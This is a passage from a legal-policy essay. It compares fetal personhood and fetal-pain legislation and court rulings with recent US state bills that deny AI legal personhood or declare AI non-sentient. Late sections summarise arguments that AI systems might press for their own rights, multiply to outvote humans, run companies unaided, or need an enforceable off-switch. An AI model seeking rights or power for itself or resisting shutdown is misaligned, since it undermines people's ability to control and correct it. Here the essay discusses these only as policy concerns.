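The medical cases are harder to attribute to personhood. Surana (2024), in *Abortion Bans Have Delayed Emergency Medical Care*, reports that Amber Thurman, who had an infection after taking abortion pills, waited 20 hours in a Georgia hospital for a routine procedure to empty her uterus. A state review committee found that the delay had a "large impact" on her death. Leading Georgia Republicans dispute that the abortion law played any role. If it did, the criminal ban alone could explain the doctors' caution. Heipt and Littell, in *Fetal Personhood Creep*, describe pharmacies and doctors refusing arthritis and ulcer drugs to women and girls who might become pregnant, but fear of the bans could also explain those refusals. The Smith case is better evidence about personhood, since removing life support was probably not an abortion.

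### Drafting a definition that applies across a whole code

A general definition changes statutes that its drafters may never have read. Before the vote, legislative staff should search the code for every use of the defined word and related terms, such as "child", "minor", "patient", "employee" and "dependent", and list what would change in each place. In Alabama, that search would have turned up the wrongful death act. A definition that excludes a being needs the same search, as does a bill that deals with AI and the unborn together, like one in Tennessee.

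Amending individual statutes is often safer than defining the fetus as a person throughout the law. California added the fetus to its murder law without making it a person elsewhere, and Kansas could give parents a tax exemption without changing its law on homicide. Legislators can see what they are voting for, although this approach takes longer and will disappoint campaigners who want a symbolic victory.

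If a legislature still wants a general definition, it should state the definition's limits. Georgia's definition of "unborn child" covers only those in the womb, which excludes frozen embryos. The legislature should also state whether the provision has any effect without further legislation. Arkansas's constitution has declared a policy of protecting unborn life from conception since 1988, but the state's supreme court held in 1994 that the declaration had no force by itself. In Alabama, a court relied partly on a similar declaration to decide a case about embryos. Arizona instructed its courts in 2021 to read all state laws as giving the unborn the same rights as other people, but a federal judge blocked the instruction from applying to legal abortions because its effect was so uncertain.

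Doctors and hospitals need answers to foreseeable hard cases before they happen. *The Tragedy of Adriana Smith* (2026) argues that unclear statutes push hospitals toward extreme measures to avoid prosecution. If the LIFE Act had included a sentence on the death of a pregnant woman, Emory could have known whether Smith's family had a choice. Setzler and Carr might not have agreed on that sentence in 2019, but they would have had to argue about it before the law passed.

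## How courts treat a legislature's claim about pain

Judges could settle what Georgia's definition of a person means, because interpreting statutes is their job. They have been much less willing to decide whether a legislature was right that a fetus feels pain. Before 2022 they rarely needed to, because they decided the cases under the viability rule. They have needed to even less since *Dobbs*, because abortion laws now require little factual support.

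### *Webster*: a declaration with no consequences yet

Missouri's legislature labeled its 1986 statement that life begins at conception a "finding". A federal appeals court struck it down, relying on a sentence from an earlier Supreme Court opinion saying that a state may not adopt one theory of when life begins to justify regulating abortion. Nearly every other section of the Missouri act regulated abortion, so the judges inferred that the statement was meant to support those sections.

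The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* (1989). It explained that the earlier sentence meant only that a state could not use a theory of when life begins to justify an abortion regulation that was otherwise unconstitutional. A state was free to hold the theory. The preamble did not itself regulate abortion, and the Court thought it could be read as a value judgment in favor of childbirth.

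The Court left federal judges free to rule on the preamble later if someone used it to restrict what the plaintiffs did. It did not hold that the preamble has no legal effect, though people sometimes describe the decision that way. Missouri had argued that the doctors and clinics lacked standing to sue because the preamble imposed no restrictions and so had not injured them. The plaintiffs replied that the preamble's purpose was to guide the reading of other laws. The preamble remained in place, and Missouri's supreme court later used it much as the plaintiffs had feared. Alabama's judges used a declaration in the state constitution in a similar way when they ruled on frozen embryos.

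Justice John Paul Stevens would have struck down the preamble. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, he argued in dissent that a legislature's declaration that life begins at conception violates the First Amendment's ban on laws establishing a religion. This objection would be harder to make to a finding about pain, which is partly why Sobran had called pain a winning issue.

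### *Gonzales*: who loses when doctors disagree

Judges examine a legislature's finding more closely when the law it supports restricts a constitutional right, as the federal ban on partial-birth abortion did. In 2000, the Supreme Court struck down a similar Nebraska law in *Stenberg v. Carhart*, partly because substantial medical authority supported the view that the method was sometimes the safest. Congress responded in 2003 with a finding that, by medical consensus, the method was never necessary, and it passed the federal ban with an exception for the woman's life but none for her health. In its *Gonzales v. Carhart* brief, the Justice Department relied on Congress's view that the law needed no health exception.

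Doctors and clinics sued before anyone had enforced the ban. One trial lasted two weeks and another almost three, and the evidence contradicted at least two of Congress's findings. Congress had found that no medical school taught the method, but witnesses showed that some did. Congress had also found a consensus among doctors, but qualified doctors disagreed with one another in court.

In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court majority acknowledged two errors in Congress's findings for the federal Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act. It said that judges have an independent duty to review facts when constitutional rights are at stake, and it refused to uphold the ban on the findings alone. It still upheld the ban, 5–4, reasoning that doctors disagreed about whether the ban would endanger women and that legislatures have "wide discretion" where medicine and science are uncertain.

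Congress had claimed a medical consensus, but the trials showed that doctors disagreed. Serious medical disagreement had counted against the legislature under *Stenberg*, but in *Gonzales* the Court counted it against the law's challengers and found it sufficient to uphold the law. Congress would have done just as well by admitting the disagreement, though its exaggeration did not hurt the law.

The ban upheld in *Gonzales* left a more common abortion method legal, and experts on both sides considered that method safe. A legislature that banned every method could not have relied on *Gonzales* in the same way. The majority also said women could still challenge the ban as it applied to a particular medical condition.

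Congress had also declared it a "medical fact" that a fetus at this stage can feel pain, and feels it more intensely than a newborn does. Cohen and Sayeed point out that the Court upheld the ban without discussing fetal pain. Its reasons were respect for fetal life, the method's resemblance to infanticide and the ethics of the medical profession. Six years later, the Ohio Attorney General (2013) and other states nonetheless treated Congress's claim as one the Court had accepted. In a brief supporting Arizona's 20-week ban, they told the justices that *Gonzales* had deferred to Congress's findings that the ban protected against fetal pain.

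### The 20-week bans and viability

Arizona's ban started at 20 weeks of gestational age. Arizona's legislature, unlike Nebraska's, cited medical articles to support its findings. In 2012 a federal trial judge upheld the ban. He reasoned that it merely limited when women could have abortions, because they could have one earlier and doctors could still perform one in a medical emergency.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge in *Isaacson v. Horne* (2013). Both sides agreed that no fetus is viable at 20 weeks, and the Supreme Court had held that no state interest could justify a ban before viability. The emergency exception made no difference because it let a doctor, rather than the woman, decide whether she could have an abortion. It also didn't matter that few women have abortions so late, because the judges said that a court must consider the women whom a law restricts.

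ACOG filed a brief about pain for the plaintiffs, and groups of doctors and nurses who opposed abortion filed one for Arizona. Teresa Collett, who had testified for Nebraska's bill, helped represent a group called Doctors on Fetal Pain. The court declined to decide which experts were right or how much deference the legislature's findings deserved. It said that scientific uncertainty let Arizona regulate how doctors performed abortions but did not "expand legislative power beyond constitutional bounds."

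One of the three judges, Andrew Kleinfeld, agreed with the result only because precedent required it. He wrote that Arizona had presented substantial medical evidence for its finding on pain and that the record gave him no basis to reject it. This is limited support for the finding, because the trial judge had turned a preliminary hearing into a final decision without warning either side, and nobody had tested the evidence at a full trial. Kleinfeld also suggested that a state concerned about pain could require anesthesia for the fetus, as Arizona did for prisoners before executing them. Utah passed such a law three years later.

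Arizona asked the Supreme Court to take the case and, if necessary, to reconsider *Roe* in light of new evidence of fetal pain. In 2014 the Court declined to hear it, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent.

The challenge to Idaho's fetal pain law nearly failed for lack of standing. In 2011 police arrested Jennie McCormack after she ended a pregnancy with pills. Prosecutors charged her under an older abortion statute. After a state court dismissed the charge, she sued over both that statute and the newer fetal pain law. The trial court found that she lacked standing to challenge the fetal pain law, according to its later opinion in *McCormack v. Hiedeman*. But her lawyer, Richard Hearn, was also a licensed physician. According to Justia's *McCormack v. Herzog* (2015), he joined the case himself and said that he intended to provide abortions before viability.

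A federal judge struck down Idaho's ban in 2013. JURIST's *Federal judge overturns Idaho abortion law* (2013) described the medical evidence behind the ban as disputed. On appeal in 2015, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the ban because the law "categorically bans some abortions before viability" (quoted in WGBH's *Idaho's Abortion Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Says*, 2015), a reason that did not depend on the medical dispute.

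Federal courts also rejected older 20-week bans that had nothing to do with fetal pain. They struck down Utah's 1991 ban in 1996 and blocked North Carolina's 1973 ban in 2019. A finding of fetal pain therefore made no difference to whether a ban survived in federal court.

Opponents of Georgia's ban sued in state court under the state constitution alone. In 2017 the state's supreme court dismissed the case without considering the legislature's findings about pain, because sovereign immunity bars suits against a state without its consent. The ban applied before viability, so a federal court would probably have blocked it, but it stayed in force.

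### Why most of the bans never reached a court

The Lozier Institute's September 2021 count listed 23 bans, only six of which had faced a lawsuit. Courts had blocked four, 18 were in effect, and Montana's was due to take effect that October.

| State | Where opponents sued | What had decided the case by September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Federal court | Viability; ban blocked |
| Idaho | Federal court | Viability; ban blocked |
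| Tennessee | Federal court | Viability; ban blocked while the state appealed |
| Missouri | Federal court | Ban blocked for the time being; appeals court rehearing the case |
| Georgia | State court | Sovereign immunity; ban in effect |
| Montana | State court | No ruling yet |

Nobody had challenged the other 17 laws, though most of them plainly conflicted with the viability rule. The rules on standing may be one reason. The three doctors who sued Arizona already performed abortions at 20 weeks or later, so the ban threatened them with prosecution. In a state where no doctor performed abortions that late, it would have been hard to find a plaintiff.

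Opponents also had to consider the risk of losing at the Supreme Court. Mary Spaulding Balch, who directed state legislation for the National Right to Life Committee, wanted the Court to rule on a fetal pain law. She saw "strong indications" that five justices would be sympathetic, according to Crosswalk (2015), a Christian website. Abortion-rights lawyers who feared she was right had good reason not to sue, because a loss could end the viability rule nationwide, while leaving a ban alone would affect a small number of women in one state.

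No court had upheld any of the 18 laws in effect on the ground that a fetus feels pain. The laws were in effect, but that does not mean judges had approved them.

### Could fetal pain be a compelling interest?

Nebraska's legislature had claimed a "compelling" interest, which can justify restricting a fundamental right if the law restricts it no more than necessary. The Supreme Court recognized such an interest in fetal life only from viability, but it had never excluded other compelling interests, and it had not ruled on fetal pain. Cohen and Sayeed thought Nebraska was trying to exploit this gap.

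They began with the simplest argument, that preventing pain is a compelling interest by itself. If it can override a constitutional right to abortion, they reasoned, it can also override lesser claims, so a state could ban all hunting, all painful experiments on animals and all meat from animals that did not die painlessly. They expected readers to find this implausible, but it is less absurd than they suggest because legislatures already have broad power over hunting, research and slaughter. The conclusion would be a problem mainly for supporters of the Nebraska act who wanted to keep eating meat.

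Cohen and Sayeed tested the stronger argument, that the state's interests in fetal pain and fetal life are compelling when combined. In their example, doctors can perform a late abortion only with a serum from chicken brains, which they can obtain only by causing the chickens terrible pain. The fetus would feel no pain. If all pain counted equally, the state could add the chickens' pain to its interest in the fetus's life and ban the abortion. Most people would find that result odd. To avoid it, a defender of the act has to explain why the pain and the life must belong to the same being, or why human pain counts for more.

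A defender of a fetal pain law could argue that a fetus capable of pain is a person under the Constitution, but that argument would contradict the precedents on viability.

Cohen and Sayeed concluded that the act should fail. Their point about painkillers implies that the ban was not narrowly tailored, and Kleinfeld's remark about anesthesia supports it. They also argued that fetal pain need not outweigh the woman's right and that the evidence didn't support the legislature's finding. That last argument has since weakened. They relied mainly on the 2005 JAMA review and wrote that nothing important had changed since, citing an article by Derbyshire, who later changed his mind.

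They admitted that the question was closer than supporters of abortion rights might like, because the Supreme Court could have upheld the Nebraska act without overruling any earlier decision. They also thought the justices might defer to the legislature's weakly supported findings, since *Stenberg* and *Gonzales* were inconsistent about deference.

### What *Dobbs* changed

*Dobbs* made that analysis largely unnecessary in federal court, because an abortion law now needs only a rational link to a legitimate interest, not a compelling one. Alito's opinion gave six examples of legitimate interests, including protecting prenatal life at all stages of development and "the mitigation of fetal pain".

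Reducing fetal pain can be a legitimate aim even if nobody knows when such pain begins. In *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court didn't say that a fetus feels pain at 15 weeks, the cutoff in Mississippi's ban, or at any other age. It didn't need to, because the interest in prenatal life was enough to support the ban.

A legislature that wants to ban abortion no longer needs a finding about pain, and an opponent gains little by refuting one. Courts now apply rational-basis review to these bans, and the Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a law reviewed this way may rest on "rational speculation" without any evidence. Challengers have to rule out every reason that could support the law, including reasons the legislature never gave.

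In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court said that someone may challenge a law by showing that the facts it depended on no longer exist. Such a challenge would rarely defeat an abortion ban, because the state can also rely on its interest in prenatal life. A law that rested entirely on a claim about sentience would be more vulnerable, though a state's lawyers can usually suggest another purpose for it.

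State constitutions can also require stricter review. Wyoming's supreme court relied on the state's constitution when it struck down an abortion ban in 2026. Other laws require doctors to warn patients about fetal pain. *Casey* allowed states to require doctors to give women information only if it was truthful and not misleading. *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, but a doctor could still argue that being forced to tell patients something false violates freedom of speech. A judge would then find it hard to avoid deciding whether the claim about pain is true.

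### Should judges defer?

The findings in a sentience law will probably stay in the statute even if they are challenged. Judges may dismiss a challenge because nobody has standing, decide it on another ground, or apply a test so lenient that the findings' accuracy hardly matters. A declaration about AI might be especially hard to challenge. An AI system that is not a legal person cannot sue, so the plaintiff would have to be a person or company harmed by the declaration. If the declaration imposed no duties, a court could put off ruling on it, as the Supreme Court did with Missouri's preamble.

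There is a good case for this deference. If judges struck down every law that some experts disputed, which the majority in *Gonzales* called a "zero tolerance policy", a minority of a profession could block policies that voters wanted. Legislatures can hold hearings for as long as they like, change a law when the evidence changes, and answer to voters for the result. A Supreme Court ruling that fetuses do or do not feel pain at 22 weeks would be much harder to undo.

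Judges may also be poor at finding facts of this kind. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Isaacson* that appeals courts often use material from outside the trial record, and cited research by the law professor Allison Orr Larsen. In 15 years of Supreme Court opinions, Larsen found more than a hundred examples of justices supporting such facts with an authority that no brief had mentioned. Neither side would have had a chance to answer that evidence.

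One argument against deference is that legislatures may not base their findings on a careful review of the evidence. Nebraska's sponsor introduced his findings before the committee had heard any witnesses, and legislators did not revise them for at least nine years. Deference makes sense if a legislature has studied the evidence and keeps its conclusions up to date, but a court that defers automatically doesn't check whether it has. Trials are better at testing evidence because lawyers can cross-examine the experts, a process that exposed Congress's two mistakes in *Gonzales*.

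Another danger is that legislators will use findings to shrink constitutional rights. *Gonzales v. Carhart and the Court's "Women's Regret" Rationale* (Turner, 2008) quotes Charles Fried's warning about Congress overturning constitutional law by "bogus fact finding". Fried was no defender of *Roe*, and had argued for the federal government on Missouri's side in *Webster*.

Critics of deference have proposed different remedies. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Alberto Gonzales v. Leroy Carhart* brief urged the justices to take a "hard look" at findings that affect fundamental rights. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), accepted that courts may sometimes tolerate an uncertain risk of harm but argued that the "blanket deference" in *Gonzales* went too far. It proposed that judges intervene when they can establish how probable the harm is. That test would have helped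 judges assess the safety of an abortion method, because doctors can count complications, but it would help much less with fetal pain, where there is nothing comparable to count.

Ziegler (2018) separates moral from scientific uncertainty in abortion cases. This distinction suggests that deference to legislatures makes most sense on moral questions, such as how much a possible pain should weigh against a woman's freedom, because judges have no special expertise in them. Whether nerve fibers reach the cortex by 22 weeks is a factual question that a trial can help answer. A judge could defer to the legislature's values and still say that its account of the anatomy was wrong or that its theory of pain was disputed.

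In *Gonzales*, the majority identified two false findings and upheld the law for other reasons. But the ruling did not remove those findings from the act or require Congress to correct them.

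## Laws that declare AI not a person or not sentient

Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it has no sentience or consciousness, or do both. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a critical summary of a report on these bills, counts four that have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. All four deny only personhood. No state has enacted a clause declaring AI non-sentient, although Missouri's Senate passed one in May 2026.

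### Laws that deny only personhood

Idaho's legislature passed the first of these laws in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an essay opposing the laws, the public debate then was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. The Idaho law was partly a reaction to campaigns for rivers and other natural objects to count as legal persons. Under the law, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood".

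North Dakota followed in April 2023. The sponsor, Cole Christensen, said that AI had expanded in the past year in ways nobody could have anticipated, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Bloomberg Law's later article *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traced the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government.

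Under Utah's 2024 law, a government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Tony Rost, director of the organization The Harder Problem, notes in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri used the same list. Washington's sponsor introduced the bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights.

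None of this wording is a claim about what AI can feel, though the laws might be unjust if an AI system turned out to be sentient.

Oklahoma's HB 3546 is the same kind of bill, although Rost calls it an "AI consciousness bill". According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, it would deny personhood to AI, animals and natural objects without changing the status of corporations. The House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026. The last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546*, on April 21, left the bill waiting for a floor vote. By June the state had passed almost no rules on AI, and the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring some of his ideas back, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

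Most of the sponsors are Republicans, but in September 2026 Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, announced a similar proposal. It would confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield people from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is concerned that people might escape responsibility for a crime because they used AI to commit it (Buczek 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

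### Bills that declare AI non-sentient

Bills in Ohio and Missouri go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "to be nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and forbid anyone to consider them "to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings." Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1474*, one of several versions of the state's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has nearly the same wording. Both bills would bar AI from marrying, owning property or serving as a company officer, and would set rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

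The non-sentience clause is hard to classify as either a finding or a definition. It is part of the operative text, and "for all purposes" could mean only that officials must treat AI as non-sentient, whether or not it is sentient. Similarly, a state can treat an adopted child as if born to the adoptive parents without misleading anyone about biology.

But Representative Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, said he was trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient", according to *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025). Taken that way, the clause is a factual claim about all present and future AI systems, not a legal fiction. The bill defines AI as any system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, expressly including artificial superintelligence. Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University, told the committee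 that this definition would also cover spellcheck. The claim is surely true of spellcheck, but nobody knows whether it will be true of future systems. The Ohio and Missouri bills refer to no evidence for their claims, whereas Nebraska's legislature referred to "substantial evidence" for its claim about fetuses.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* had three hearings between October 21 and November 13, 2025, but no recorded vote by the middle of 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends.

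Missouri's first version of the bill died in May 2025, according to BillTrack50. In early 2026 the House Committee on Emerging Issues approved a new version 10 to 0, after a hearing at which nobody spoke against it (Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records another favorable vote on March 30 but no vote by the full House.

The Missouri Senate included the same act in a larger bill, SB 1012, which also regulated political advertisements and companion chatbots, and passed it on May 6. Six days later, according to the tracking site FastDemocracy, the House committee that had approved the smaller bill voted against SB 1012. The vote was unanimous, according to the Columbia Missourian. Witnesses had complained about liability, vague mandates and drafting errors. The committee had already accepted a non-sentience clause in the smaller bill, so that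 clause was probably not why SB 1012 failed.

| State and bill | AI non-personhood | AI non-sentience clause | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | Yes | No | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Yes | No | Law since 2023 |
| Utah, HB 249 | Yes | No | Law since 2024; challenged in state court |
| Tennessee, SB 837 | Yes | No | Law since April 28, 2026 |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Yes | No | Passed the House; no Senate vote |
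| Ohio, HB 469 | Yes | Yes | Three hearings in 2025; no vote by mid-2026 |
| Missouri, SB 1012 | Yes | Yes | Passed the Senate; House committee rejected it in May 2026 |
| Missouri, HB 1746 and 1769 | Yes | Yes | Approved in committee; no vote by the full House |
| Wisconsin, AB 959 | Yes | Yes | Did not become law |
| Kentucky, Camuel's proposal | Yes | Not reported | Announced in September 2026 |

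Commentators often get these details wrong. Rost, for example, listed Tennessee's bill as pending after it had become law.

### How Tennessee's bill lost its clause on the unborn

Tennessee's law began as a bill that covered both the unborn and machines. Senator Mark Pody and Representative Michele Reneau, both Republicans, filed it on February 4, 2025, to change definitions that apply throughout the state code. *House Bill 849* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2025), the House version, excludes AI, software and machines from the definitions of "person", "natural person" and "life". It also defines "human being" as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, including the unborn "from fertilization to full gestation".

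The sponsors explained the bill entirely in terms of AI, and neither mentioned embryos. In the Tennessee House GOP press release *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, they cited AI candidates for office, AI chief executives and the suicides of people who had become attached to chatbots. Pody wanted to draw a line between AI and "God-created life".

The bill did not directly call an embryo a person. It also defined a "natural person" as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, without mentioning the unborn. But a judge could have read the two definitions together and concluded that an embryo was a natural person. Alabama's supreme court had reached a similar result with less support. Unlike Georgia's definition of an unborn child, the bill's was not limited to the womb, so it could have covered frozen embryos.

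The bill defined "life" as the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter. That definition would have applied throughout a code that also covers life insurance, although courts would presumably have ignored it there.

Tennessee Fertility Advocates objected to the words about fertilization. Its co-founder Mollie Walker told the Nashville Scene that IVF in Tennessee would be over if any language about personhood passed. That was probably too strong, since Tennessee had written access to IVF into law in 2025, and the Alabama clinics that stopped treatment because of a ruling nobody had planned for resumed it within weeks. But Tennessee's definition could have led to a similar ruling.

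Jeffrey Keenan runs a center in Knoxville that stores more than 1,500 single embryos and 500 sets of two or more. He believes that life begins at conception, but he worried that a laboratory mistake could lead to a homicide charge. He also thought it wrong to call every embryo a human life, because many could never survive to birth. According to the Nashville Scene, many IVF advocates share his Christian belief about conception. They worried about the legal effect of putting the wording in the code, regardless of whether they agreed with it as a statement of faith.

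The bill sat in a House subcommittee for a year. On April 6, 2026, the Senate replaced the whole text, as LegiList's *SB 837* records. The new version dropped the definitions of human being, natural person and life, and provided only that "person" does not include AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". According to FastDemocracy, the Senate passed it 26 to 6, the House passed it 93 to 2, and it became law on April 28. The Nashville Scene reports that legislators removed the words about fertilization but does not establish that they did so because of the advocates' objections.

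The final law is much easier to understand than the original bill. It stops courts from reading "person" in a Tennessee statute to include a machine. A legislator voting on the original would have had to work out its effect on every statute that mentions a human being.

### Kalantry's study: a test that leaves out corporations

Idaho and Utah protect embryos in their criminal laws but deny personhood to AI. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, law professor Kalantry asks how legislators justified both positions. She reviewed the laws' legislative history, interviewed the Utah sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, by telephone, and emailed the Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, now a state senator.

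Brooks had told the Utah House that "a person is a person, and a tree is not." In the interview he said that AI might eventually show humanlike features but that "basic principles suggest they are not people." When Kalantry asked about embryos, he replied that "pre-birth entities are persons." Nichols' office answered that AI personhood would undermine natural rights, which it said come from human dignity and the Creator, and would cause confusion by giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations.

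Kalantry concludes that both states use genetics as the test, so that all genetic humans are persons and nothing else is. But both states recognize corporations, which have no genes, as legal persons. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of corporations and other bodies that the state recognized before July 1, 2022. Kalantry argues that the legislatures made an exception for corporations without giving a reason, and that such inconsistent reasoning erodes trust in the legislatures.

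Her evidence for a purely genetic test is thin. She relied heavily on two sponsors, one of whom answered by email three years after the vote, and other legislators may have had different reasons. Nichols' reply also mentions individual accountability, which has nothing to do with genes. Utah's law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations "of a person other than an individual", so it seems aimed at the kind of personhood corporations have.

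The legislators' best reply is that corporations are persons because of the people behind them. A commentary reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026) makes this argument in defense of Ohio's bill. Directors and executives owe legal duties, lawyers can question them under oath, and courts can sometimes hold them personally liable. On this view, a corporation is a way of organizing human action, so a legislature can consistently recognize humans for their own sake and corporations for the sake of the people who use them, without recognizing AI.

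This reply answers Kalantry's charge of inconsistency, but it changes the test. AI systems also have people behind them, including the developers and owners whom the Ohio bill would make liable. A defender therefore has to add that a corporation can act only through people, whereas an AI system can act without anyone deciding what it does. That difference would disappear if a company let AI make all its decisions. The reply also overstates how much corporate personhood helps injured people, because limited liability protects shareholders and, as Kalantry notes, courts rarely set it aside.

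### Why supporters want these laws

Supporters most often cite accountability, fearing that a company will blame its software when something goes wrong. *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2026) quotes Maynard as saying his Oklahoma bill would stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports Ohio's bill, described a company that deploys an AI agent, lets it cause financial or physical harm and then denies responsibility.

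Many sponsors also have a religious or moral reason. Claggett told Evans that human beings differ from machines because they bear the image of God. Maynard said that rights come from the Creator and that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. People who believe this don't need evidence about machine consciousness to reach their conclusion. But a hammer is a poor comparison for judging whether AI could ever be sentient, since nobody has a theory on which a hammer might be.

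Some secular groups also oppose legal personhood for AI. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes a 2026 declaration by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The declaration opposes both granting AI legal personhood and designing AI that would deserve it. The second demand implies that a machine might one day deserve personhood, which Claggett denies.

*The Rights Monster* (2026), by Hoel and the institute's president, Aguirre, is the fullest secular case. They separate two routes to legal personhood, one for human beings, who have rights because of what they are, and one for corporations, which have rights because that is useful to people. They argue that AI should not get personhood by either route.

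On the first route, Hoel and Aguirre argue that a being deserves humanlike rights only if it is a single, lasting subject of experiences that feel good or bad. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even if today's systems were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for such rights, partly because advanced AI increasingly works as a swarm of agents without a single, lasting self.

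The second route worries them because AI could use a few rights to get more. AI systems can argue for their own rights, and people readily see them as human. They can also be copied, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) gives a nearer example, a type of company Delaware is exploring that an AI agent could run entirely by itself. Corporations can spend money to influence elections, so an agent running one could too.

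Corporate rights have grown over several centuries, which is good evidence that a practical legal status can expand. But corporations still cannot vote, so an AI system with the same status would not get a vote by copying itself. The argument about voting applies to giving AI the political rights of a human citizen, which is a much larger step.

The paper supports the existing laws less than its conclusion suggests. Hoel says it would be wrong to rule out personhood merely because AI runs on silicon, yet Tennessee's law excludes "any type of machine". The four laws also leave corporations as they are and, as AI Frontiers points out, don't address whether a company needs a human to run it. The Ohio and Missouri bills address this by barring AI from serving as an officer, director or manager. Ohio's bar might still not stop an AI-run Delaware company from operating there, since the law of the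 state where a company is formed usually governs its internal affairs.

The paper also does not support a non-sentience clause. Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness, and they recommend building networks with as little capacity for it as possible, advice that would be pointless if no AI system could ever be conscious.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to the fear that giving AI systems rights would mean losing control of them. They argue that American law could require an off-switch even in an AI system with fundamental rights, because courts already balance one person's rights against danger to others. Deleting the system permanently might violate its rights, but suspending it and storing its state usually would not. An off-switch would help only if people could still operate it, which a legal argument cannot establish.

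### Why critics think the laws are premature

Critics of non-sentience clauses mainly object that legislators are settling a question that scientists have not settled. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, but even a one in four chance is far too high to justify a law that permanently declares AI non-sentient. Rost adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. A clause limited to current systems would therefore be much easier to defend.

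The Ohio hearings did little to fill the gap. The listed witnesses were the sponsor, the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI company, a technology trade group, a medical freedom group and Scott, the cybersecurity specialist. None represented a body that studies consciousness. The committee was considering a scientific and philosophical claim, but it heard hardly any specialists in either subject. The 1981 subcommittee, by comparison, had heard scientists on a moral question and turned away people trained in ethics.

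Scott testified that the bill should say "consciousness" instead of "sentience", because animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision makers. By consciousness he meant autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. The choice of word matters because those abilities might bear on whether a being can take responsibility for its actions, but pain is bad for a dog even without them.

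Laws that deny only personhood are easier to defend, and the critics are less certain about them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on whether AI should ever have legal personhood. The AI Frontiers essay makes a practical case for keeping the option open. An advanced AI agent might cause harm that no particular person could have foreseen, making it hard to prove anyone was at fault. If the agent could own property, a court could fine it or cut off its computing power. These penalties would give an agent with its own goals a reason to obey, whether or not it felt anything. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work. It also suggests narrower laws, such as bans on human-AI marriage or AI voting.

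Kalantry opposes AI personhood today but thinks it "very premature" to decide what rights AI should have, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. No court has granted AI personhood, so the laws change little for now and mainly prevent a judge from granting it later.

Supporters can answer that this is a reason to pass these laws. Deciding whether machines can own property has enormous consequences, and elected legislators are better placed to do it than a judge in a single lawsuit. A later legislature can also repeal the ban by an ordinary vote. This is a fair defense of a personhood ban as a default rule, but legislators may never revisit it. Nebraska's legislature did not revise its findings on fetal pain for at least nine years, and Rost found no sunset clause in any of the AI laws or bills he reviewed.

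Rost also worries that declaring the question closed could discourage research. He compares it to a 1996 law that forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend money promoting gun control. The law did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent. He concedes that the AI bills do not touch research funding, so the comparison shows only that institutions can react to a law more strongly than its words require.

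### Does the liability aim need a sentience clause?

A legislature can make companies pay for harm caused by their AI without deciding whether the AI can feel, because sentience doesn't determine who is liable for damage. Courts hold corporations liable even though corporations feel nothing, and when a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner even though the dog can feel.

Legal personhood matters more to liability, but less than supporters suggest. Kalantry fears that personhood would shield developers and leave an injured human to sue an AI that might own nothing. That could happen if the law protected developers as it protects shareholders. But personhood does not always protect whoever is in charge, since an employer is usually liable for harm an employee causes at work, even though the employee is a person.

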